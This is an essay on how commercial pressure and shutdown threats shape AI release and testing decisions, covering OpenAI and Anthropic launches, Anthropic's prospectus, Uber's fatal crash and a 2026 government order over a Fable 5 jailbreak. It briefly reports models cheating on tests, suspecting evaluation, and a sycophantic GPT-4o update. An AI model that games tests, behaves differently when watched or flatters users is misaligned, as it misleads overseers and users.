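Commercial pressure is the prospect that delaying a release or adding safeguards will lose a company money, customers, investors or market position. Nearly every AI company is under this pressure nearly all the time, so its presence explains little about a particular release. It is more useful to ask how the pressure reached the people preparing the release and what they then did differently. Pressure can reach them in at least four ways.

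A rival's launch date can shorten testing even if nobody decides to test less. Executives pick a release date that beats the rival's, and staff plan the announcement around it. Testing comes near the end because testers need a nearly finished model. If training runs two weeks late and the release date doesn't move, the testers lose two weeks.

When a company gives investors a growth forecast that depends on releasing a new model every few months, a delay means a missed target, a lower share price and more trouble raising money. An executive who wants to avoid this can release on schedule with fewer safeguards, or interpret an ambiguous test result favorably.

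Fixed costs, which a company owes however much it sells, make delaying a release more expensive because the delay doesn't reduce them. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a month and need $60 million of computing to run. A company that rents computers by the hour would lose $40 million by waiting a month, because it would forgo the revenue but save the rent. A company that has already committed to paying for the computers would lose the full $100 million unless it could find another use for them, so it has more reason to cut a month of testing.

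Pressure to increase engagement, meaning how much people use a product and how often they return, can make a model worse even without a release deadline. Companies try new versions on a sample of users and tend to keep the ones people like. They can also train a model directly on users' ratings. Extra weeks of testing won't help if the company takes users' approval as proof that the new version is good.

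### GPT-4o and the May deadline

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model for text, speech and images, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Two months later, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (The Washington Post, 2024) reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that safety staff felt pressed to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. The staff had about a week for a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began.

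OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing was squeezed and OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

The hurried week of testing covered only the evaluation under OpenAI's safety framework, which then dealt with hacking, weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, almost three months after the launch, also describes more than 100 outside testers who had worked on successive versions since early March. The card rates GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion and low for the rest, and the framework allowed release at medium. The deadline did not force OpenAI to release every feature it had shown on stage. The company held back the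 new voice feature, then postponed it by another month in June, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that chief executive Sam Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. Even if the parents prove that Altman moved the date, they would still have to show that the earlier launch contributed to their son's death. The tests that OpenAI rushed through that week covered weapons and hacking, and more time for them might have revealed nothing about long conversations with a distressed teenager.

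In September 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The change didn't set a minimum time for testing.

### Days for o3, months for GPT-4

In April 2025, just before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers now had days to evaluate new models. Some of those testing o3 had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. One, who was then testing o3, called the new approach "reckless". Another, who had tested GPT-4, said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

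The same article also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released, which a former member of its technical staff considered bad practice. OpenAI answered that the versions were "basically identical". It defended the shorter timetable by saying it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

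METR, one of the outside organisations that tested o3, wrote when the model came out that its evaluation was relatively short and used simple tools. It expected that more effort would have improved the model's performance. Short tests are a concern because testers who don't get the best performance out of a model will underestimate what a determined user could do with it.

OpenAI did not go back to six months. The updated Preparedness Framework it published that same week relies more on automated tests, so that evaluation can keep up with more frequent releases. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

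### The update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong. In training this version, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

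Before the launch, the automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users who get the new version with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the good test results, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

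Nobody has reported a deadline in this case, and another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. The commercial pressure lay in OpenAI's use of users' approval as a measure of success. The motive need not have been greed, since a company that wants to make something useful will naturally ask whether people like it. But approval also keeps users coming back, so a model that tries too hard to please them is profitable, at least for a while, and the company has less reason to look for the error.

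OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when measurements looked good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to add tests for sycophancy. Withdrawing the update was easy because OpenAI hosted the model itself and could restore the previous version within about a day.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained that they missed the old model, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

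### Outside testers in 2026

By July 2026, some outside testers were again complaining that they had days to test models when they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers also often share a single connection to the model with a cap on requests, so they reach the cap before they finish testing.

If a thorough evaluation takes 10,000 attempts and four organisations share a connection that allows 1,000 a day, each gets 250 a day and needs 40 days to finish. In a five-day window, each could make 1,250 attempts, an eighth of the total, and another five days would raise that to only 2,500. Giving each organisation its own connection with a cap of 2,000 a day would let all of them finish in the original five days. A developer can therefore weaken a test considerably by limiting access, even without shortening the test, and may be able to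 fix the problem by raising the limit instead of delaying the launch.

Some of the difficulty of testing models has little to do with developers' schedules. Besides recognising tests, models now sometimes cheat on them. Good tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a harder hacking test, his firm would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He said the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for this information.

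Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers get little time and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A tester who complains loudly about having only four days may get no access next time, so complaints probably understate how common the problem is. OpenAI's November agreements with four testing organisations should help with access, but it is too early to say whether they have changed any launch.

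After the Hugging Face break-in, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that external release is no longer the important barrier to harm. If he is right, delaying launch further would come too late to address some of the worst risks, and testers need access during training.

### Two launches on September 22

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Ten days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed within hours with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AFP reported that the companies were under pressure to earn returns on huge investments while low-cost competitors, particularly Chinese ones, were gaining on them (*Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, The Straits Times).

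The three models were cheaper alternatives to systems that the companies already sold, so the releases were less hypocritical than their awkward timing made them look. Anthropic claimed that Opus 5.5 matched its flagship, Fable, on most tasks at a 20 per cent lower price, and Sol and Luna were cheaper, faster versions of GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had asked companies to slow how fast they improve AI's abilities. A company can do that while selling existing abilities more cheaply, although lower prices do let more people use them.

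Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 the same safeguards as Fable for cybersecurity, biology and the design of AI models, so an older and weaker model answers any request that looks risky. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 was the company's best-behaved model so far. The same tests showed that Opus 5.5 often suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

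Nobody has reported that either company shortened its tests to launch that day. A company can't prepare a model in an afternoon, so OpenAI could at most have responded to Anthropic's announcement by releasing a finished model sooner than planned. OpenAI also held back a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month. The launches show that both companies kept competing on price after their chief executives had called for restraint, but are weak evidence about how carefully either company tested its models.

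### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its public prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left many figures blank, but two amendments in November filled in most of them. These figures show the fixed costs of a leading AI developer unusually clearly.

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
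| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion |
| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, July to September | loss of $0.57 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, September 30 | $131.8 billion |
| Purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion |
| Part of those due by September 30, 2027 | $70.7 billion |

The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but that number is misleading because about $94 billion of it is an accounting charge that Anthropic did not have to pay anyone. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that the charge arose because Anthropic's rising value made the notes it had issued to investors worth more.

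The $900.9 billion figure comes from the November 10 amendment and is the total of signed purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and supporting infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion of it falls before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Other reports give different totals. In September, Reuters reported $518 billion from a confidential draft, covering six partners over about a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. MarketWatch later added together contracts on different terms to reach a total of up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the filing's total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion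 that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts.

Anthropic could avoid some of its spending commitments. Of the $895.4 billion total in the November 2 amendment, about $213.8 billion depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining amount, roughly $680 billion, is harder to avoid. The SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows termination on 90 days' notice from March. Under the much stricter Amazon contract, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay Amazon any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

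Anthropic has enough money to meet the commitments that fall due by September 2027. It had $131.8 billion at the end of September and raised roughly another $105 billion in November from its share sale and a private placement, over three times what falls due in the twelve months to September 2027. The years after that look harder, because the remaining $381 billion due by the end of 2030 comes to about $117 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. It has to keep growing to pay for computers it has already ordered, and it expects new models to bring that growth. A draft of the prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

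For now, though, Anthropic has too few computers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. This was a major reason a second-quarter operating profit became a loss. While demand exceeds supply, delaying a release doesn't leave computers idle, because Anthropic can use them to sell more of its existing models. It could also move capacity out of research. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers.

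Fixed costs would put Anthropic under pressure if demand fell short. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for this by basing its purchases on a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning it expects to do better about nine times in ten. Its purchase commitments have grown a great deal since then, and outsiders can't check the forecast behind them.

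### What investors expect

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, or about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors paying that price are counting on growth. Growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, which thezvi attributes partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, one or two disappointing models can noticeably affect the figures that investors watch.

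Investors can also react before any company delays a release. In the two trading days after Amodei's September essay, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, lost more than $600 billion because traders feared that slower AI development would mean less spending on chips. Hindustan Times reports that shares recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less, and as investors warmed to a new assistant from Meta. The sell-off put pressure on what executives say, but it doesn't show that Amodei or Altman changed a release.

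Ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so they will have to put pressure on the company through the share price. A lower price makes raising money more expensive and makes employees who own shares poorer. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares rose by a third that day, and keeping the promise after a bad quarter would be stronger evidence of his commitment.

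Anthropic's draft prospectus warns that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News. Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so this is not an admission that Anthropic is cutting its tests. The prospectus also says that the company must divide limited funds among computing, staff and safety, but it gives no figure for safety spending.

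Anthropic published a figure showing that about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, Hindustan Times reports. It is hard to know what share would be right, even if 6 per cent sounds low for a company founded on safety. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, while research on how a model can deceive people may need rather little. The figure also leaves out salaries, covers only a week, and depends on what Anthropic counted as safety work. Figures covering several years would be more useful, especially if they showed the share falling whenever a launch was near.

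### Did pressure shorten the tests?

An outsider who knows only that a company tested a model for a week can't tell whether the company was in a hurry. It may have automated work that people used to do by hand, or the model may differ only slightly from one it has already tested, as cheaper versions often do. Testers may also have spent months on earlier versions and used the last week only for a final check.

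Greater efficiency probably explains part of the drop in testing time from GPT-4 to o3, but hardly all of it. GPT-4's testers had six months, or about 26 weeks, so o3's testers, with one week, would have had to work about 26 times as fast to do the same amount of testing. Software can easily manage that with questions that a program can ask and mark. It is much harder to believe of people looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which can take two months to find. However, OpenAI may not have used all of GPT-4's six months well, and by 2025 its testers had earlier reasoning models to learn from.

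The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger for the GPT-4o launch, because OpenAI's leaders set the date before testing was finished and a member of the testing team admitted that the timing was squeezed. It is still unclear whether longer testing would have changed the decision.

The most useful evidence would be the test plan from before anyone chose a launch date. If the company later dropped tests from that plan without replacing them, better tools do not explain the reduced testing. Records of how many attempts testers made would be more useful than the number of days they had. It would also help to know whether they asked for more time and what answer they got.

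Comparing a company's launches with each other could also help show why testing got shorter. If better tools are the cause, testing should get shorter whether or not a rival is about to launch, while if competition is the cause, it should shrink most when a rival's launch is close, even for models that change a lot. Someone could also run the full set of tests on a model after its release. If these found a dangerous capability that the shorter tests had missed, then cutting the tests did damage, whatever the reason for the cut.

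The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. Suppose a company hurries 10 of its 40 launches, and reporters hear of a dispute over testing in 60 per cent of the hurried launches and 5 per cent of the others. The press will cover six hurried launches and one or two normal ones, so readers will conclude that the company hurries about 80 per cent of its launches, when the true figure is 25 per cent. The error can go the other way at a company whose staff never talk to the press, because its hurried launches stay out of the news.

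All three of the older cases concern OpenAI, which has many users and a number of former employees willing to criticise it, so they can't show that OpenAI rushes releases more than Google or xAI does. In two of them, the complaints came from people unhappy enough to speak to a newspaper. The account of the sycophantic update came from OpenAI itself, which had a strong incentive to present an embarrassing failure as an honest mistake, though it also disclosed that its own testers had had doubts.

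## When the organisation or project may be shut down

A company, or a team inside one, may not exist by the time a safer version of its system is ready. Its choice is different from the one OpenAI faced with GPT-4o. OpenAI could have launched a month after Google's conference, and it would have lost some attention but stayed in business.

### What counts as a shutdown threat

A shutdown threat is a credible prospect that an organisation, project or product will end unless those in charge do what someone demands. Suppose an AI start-up has enough cash to last until July, and its main investor says she will stop funding it unless it launches by June. This is a shutdown threat because she can withhold the money, and the whole company would close without it.

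A cheaper rival might put the same start-up out of business, but that is ordinary competition, because the rival has made no demand that the founders could meet to save the company. An accountant who tells the founders that the cash runs out in July is warning them about something he doesn't control. If the investor would pay in any case, she is bluffing. If the founders believe her, the bluff affects the launch as much as a real threat would, so their beliefs at the time matter as well as what she did later.

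Many people besides investors can threaten the survival of an organisation or project. A regulator can bar a product, a chief executive can cancel a project, and employees can threaten to leave together, as most of OpenAI's did after its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

The effect of a shutdown threat also depends on whether the whole organisation or only one project would close, because different people lose in each case. When a parent company closes a project, the parent's shareholders keep the rest of the business, but the project's managers lose their jobs. Those managers may therefore take risks with the parent's money and reputation that the parent would refuse.

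A threat of shutdown pushes a company to release a system sooner if the demand is for a launch, and to delay it if the demand is for a repair. Often the demand is unclear. When a chief executive says only that he is "reviewing" a project, its managers have to guess what would save it. They will probably guess visible progress, which is easier to show than safety.

### Gambling for resurrection

Economists say a failing firm is "gambling for resurrection" when it takes a bad bet because only a win can save it. The standard example is an insolvent bank that lends to very risky borrowers at high interest. The owners keep their bank if the borrowers repay, but if the borrowers default, the loss falls on depositors or on the government that insures them. The bet is attractive to the owners because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Many American savings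 and loan associations made such bets in the 1980s.

An AI company can face the same choice. Suppose it can release a system now or wait and make it safer. If it releases now, the system succeeds with probability 0.7, and success is worth 100 to the owners. If it waits, the probability rises to 0.95, but success is worth only 80 because rivals have taken some of the customers. A failure does 400 worth of harm to outsiders and leaves the owners with nothing, the same as if the company closed.

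| | Owners expect | Outsiders expect to lose | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship now | 0.70 × 100 = 70 | 0.30 × 400 = 120 | −50 |
| Wait, and the company survives | 0.95 × 80 = 76 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | 56 |
| Wait, and the company closes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Owners who face no shutdown threat wait, because waiting is worth 76 to them and releasing the system is worth 70. If waiting means closure, they release it, because closure would leave them with nothing. They are no greedier than before and have the same information, but owners and outsiders together would be better off by 50 if the company closed instead.

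This result depends heavily on the owners not paying for the harm. If a failure cost them more than about 233, they would expect to lose money by shipping (70 − 0.3 × 233 ≈ 0) and would accept closure. But a company about to close is unlikely to have that much, and limited liability prevents anyone from collecting the rest from its owners.

Even an uncertain threat can make the owners ship. In this example, an 8 per cent chance that waiting leads to closure is enough, because shipping and waiting were almost equally good for them to begin with. If success after waiting were worth the full 100, the chance of closure would have to reach 26 per cent to make them ship.

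The size of the harm to outsiders affects the overall value of shipping but not the owners' decision. If the harm from a failure were 200 instead of 400, shipping would be worth 10 overall, which is better than closing the company but still much worse than waiting. The example also leaves out compromises, such as releasing the system to twenty hospitals under supervision, which could satisfy an investor with much less risk to everyone else.

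An investor could also fund the delay in return for a share. Waiting is worth 76 to the owners, so if everyone agreed on the numbers and the delay cost less than that, both sides would gain. In practice, the investor may be sceptical, having heard many founders ask for a few more months. The threat is therefore hardest to escape for a company that can't prove its delay is worthwhile.

### Threatened organisations can also freeze

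Organisational psychologists have described nearly the opposite reaction. *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), by Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, draws on earlier studies to argue that threats tend to make individuals, groups and organisations more rigid. People under threat take in less information and fall back on what they know best. Organisations move decisions to the top, save money and tighten control. This can work well against a familiar danger but badly when circumstances have changed.

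A threatened AI company that behaved this way might drop its more adventurous products. But rigidity can also be unsafe, because the habit a company falls back on may be to ship a new model every few months. If a few executives make all the decisions, a tester's doubts are also less likely to reach them. The same bad release could therefore come from executives who gamble, knowing the risk, or from rigid ones who may never have heard of it.

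The more likely reaction probably depends on what would save the organisation. A company that can survive by cutting costs has a reason to avoid accidents, but if only a hit product can save it, caution seems only to delay its closure.

### Financial trouble and accidents in other industries

Some of the best-known evidence comes from airlines. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents afterwards, and the link was stronger for smaller carriers. An operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with roughly 5 per cent fewer accidents.

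This effect is modest. An airline that would otherwise have had 20 accidents would have had 19. Rose related accidents to earlier profits, so passengers deserting an airline after a crash can't easily explain the link. Bad management still could, since poor managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance.

Debt seems to matter for product safety too. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam, 2017) found that more indebted firms were more likely to recall products and that their recalls tended to be more serious. Recalls are an imperfect measure of product failures, because a firm has to find and admit a defect before recalling a product. If firms short of money put off expensive recalls, recall data understate the link between debt and product failures.

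In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that worker injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell, and dropped after its cash flow improved. They used several methods to separate the effect of money from other differences between companies, so their study is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison of rich and poor companies.

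These studies are evidence against the idea that financial trouble usually makes firms more careful, but they don't show that the firms were gambling on a big win. A factory short of cash may put off repairing a machine simply because it can't afford the repair. Most indebted firms are also in no immediate danger of closing, so the studies measure the effects of something milder than a shutdown threat. Repeating the studies on AI developers would be difficult because there are few developers and nobody counts their accidents in a standard way.

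### Uber's self-driving cars

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had not yet released the system as a product, but it was running an unfinished version around people who had not agreed to take part.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk.

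When the software calculated that a crash was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, in case the alarm was false, and not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with theirs. When Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, reconstructed the crash with a standard Volvo, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

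With those protections gone, Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The agency traced these three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

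About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It told investigators that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking easy enough for one person. The investigators concluded that the change had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, yet supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras in the cars.

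The official list of causes does not include a shutdown threat, or pressure to show progress. Those parts of the story come from journalists.

Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, reportedly considered closing the self-driving unit. The New York Times reported this soon after the crash, according to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, and again in August 2018, in an article summarised in ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*. The August article put the unit's losses at $100 million to $200 million a quarter. Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car* cites a New Yorker profile, for which Khosrowshahi gave an interview, that also reported he had considered closure because of the billions the project would cost. These reports are good evidence that closure was a real possibility.

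The reports differ on what changed his mind. In the New Yorker's account, he kept the unit after talking to its head, Eric Meyhofer. The Times wrote in August that a briefing in Pittsburgh, days before the crash, had convinced him and other executives to continue. If the Times is right, closure was still possible when the unit removed the second operator in the autumn, but had become much less likely by the night Herzberg died. The people running the tests may not have known that the risk of closure had fallen. These reports also don't say that Khosrowshahi told the unit to impress him or close. The unit's leaders may have seen that it could be closed and worked out for themselves how to prevent that.

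Seven current and former employees told Business Insider in 2018 that the leaders feared cancellation and wanted to win Khosrowshahi over with a smooth demonstration, which staff called "Dara's ride". Directors earned around $1 million a year, and some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

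The engineers gave a safety reason for suppressing sudden manoeuvres, though this sequence looks damning. Such manoeuvres can cause crashes when other drivers aren't paying attention, and the engineers expected the human operator to handle real emergencies. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing them may be technically reasonable in an unfinished system, but concluded that Uber's design had reduced safety. A smoother ride may have been the purpose of the suppression or a welcome side effect. Business Insider later reported that Khosrowshahi and Meyhofer had played down the story and implied that it was inaccurate, but the publication stood by its reporting.

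Competition explains much of the same behaviour. Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by a human driver, while Google's sister company Waymo had averaged almost 5,600, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. Uber hoped to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. Its cars had covered a million test miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the time of the crash. A unit in a hurry to catch up with Waymo would have wanted those miles even if its chief executive had supported the project.

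Uber had also behaved recklessly before anyone threatened to close the unit. In 2016, under a chief executive who was strongly committed to self-driving cars, it began testing in San Francisco without a permit and refused to apply for one until California revoked the cars' registrations. The fear of closure probably added to the pressure in 2017, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused the removal of the second operator or any other decision.

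The evidence is also mixed on whether the managers were gambling. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes an email that Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, reportedly sent to top management days before the crash, warning that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". Executives who read that and carried on were accepting a known risk. But one engineer described a unit whose teams didn't know which features other teams had disabled, and several colleagues said Meyhofer grew frustrated with people he saw as naysayers. These accounts are closer to the rigidity that Staw and his co-authors described.

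After the crash, Uber stopped its tests, closed its Arizona operation and laid off 300 people there. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put two operators back in each car and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Both safeguards had evidently been feasible before the crash. The unit was still under pressure, and that September its senior team had heard that it needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". Most of the same managers remained in charge, but another death would probably have ended the project, and Uber had promised not to resume without Pennsylvania's authorisation. Uber sold the unit to another developer, Aurora, in 2020.

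### The order against Fable 5

The threat of closure can push a company towards safety if an unsafe release would cause the closure. The US government roughly tested this idea in June 2026.

On June 9 Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three days later, on a Friday evening, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (CADE) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both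 models for everyone.

The order ended access to two products but did not affect Anthropic's other models. By then the threat was that the ban would continue until the company acted, but the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote publicly that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem, after which the controls would end and Fable would return to general release.

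Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the problem was a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

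Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company wrote that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry, but it supported a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

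Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and it ran the comparisons itself. The officials also had some reason to worry. They had learned within three days of the launch that outsiders could bypass a safeguard on an unusually capable model, and they couldn't know that evening whether the next bypass would be worse. But this would have more easily justified a short pause while experts looked into the report than a ban based on nationality, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

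### How access returned

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls on both models ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. By Anthropic's account, it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing for joint research. The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic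 agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The repair probably made the public only slightly safer, because attackers who can't use Fable may be able to find the same flaws with weaker models. The promise of early access may matter more, because government testers could catch a worse problem before a launch. But the organisations using Mythos to find holes in their own defences lost access to it for two weeks.

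Anthropic's cooperation is also weak evidence that it came to agree with the government. Bove, citing Politico, notes that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's share sale was approaching, and investors would have worried about a government that could switch off its best product at any time. The company was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. It therefore had good reason to settle even if it thought the order was a mistake.

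### The delay of GPT-5.6

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government held back GPT-5.6 with a request rather than an order. The same government had just forced a rival to disable its best models, so OpenAI could reasonably fear similar treatment if it refused, though the published accounts do not report an explicit threat.

Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI did more testing and met with officials before the wider launch in July. The article doesn't mention any flaws the tests found or any safeguards OpenAI added because of them. Tests that find nothing can still be valuable, since they make a serious undiscovered flaw less likely. But the article doesn't show whether the model released in July was safer than the one OpenAI had a few weeks earlier.

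### When a threat produces safety

A demand is better designed if the company has to make its system less dangerous to meet it. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the June order by blocking foreigners and leaving the jailbreak in place for everyone else. The condition that Sacks described was better because the product's return depended on a repair.

Someone also has to be able to tell a real repair from one made for show. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable, but the ban looks harder to justify if the old safeguards were already so good. If officials lifted a threat once a company had made enough promises, whatever the tests found, companies would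 mostly learn to make promises.

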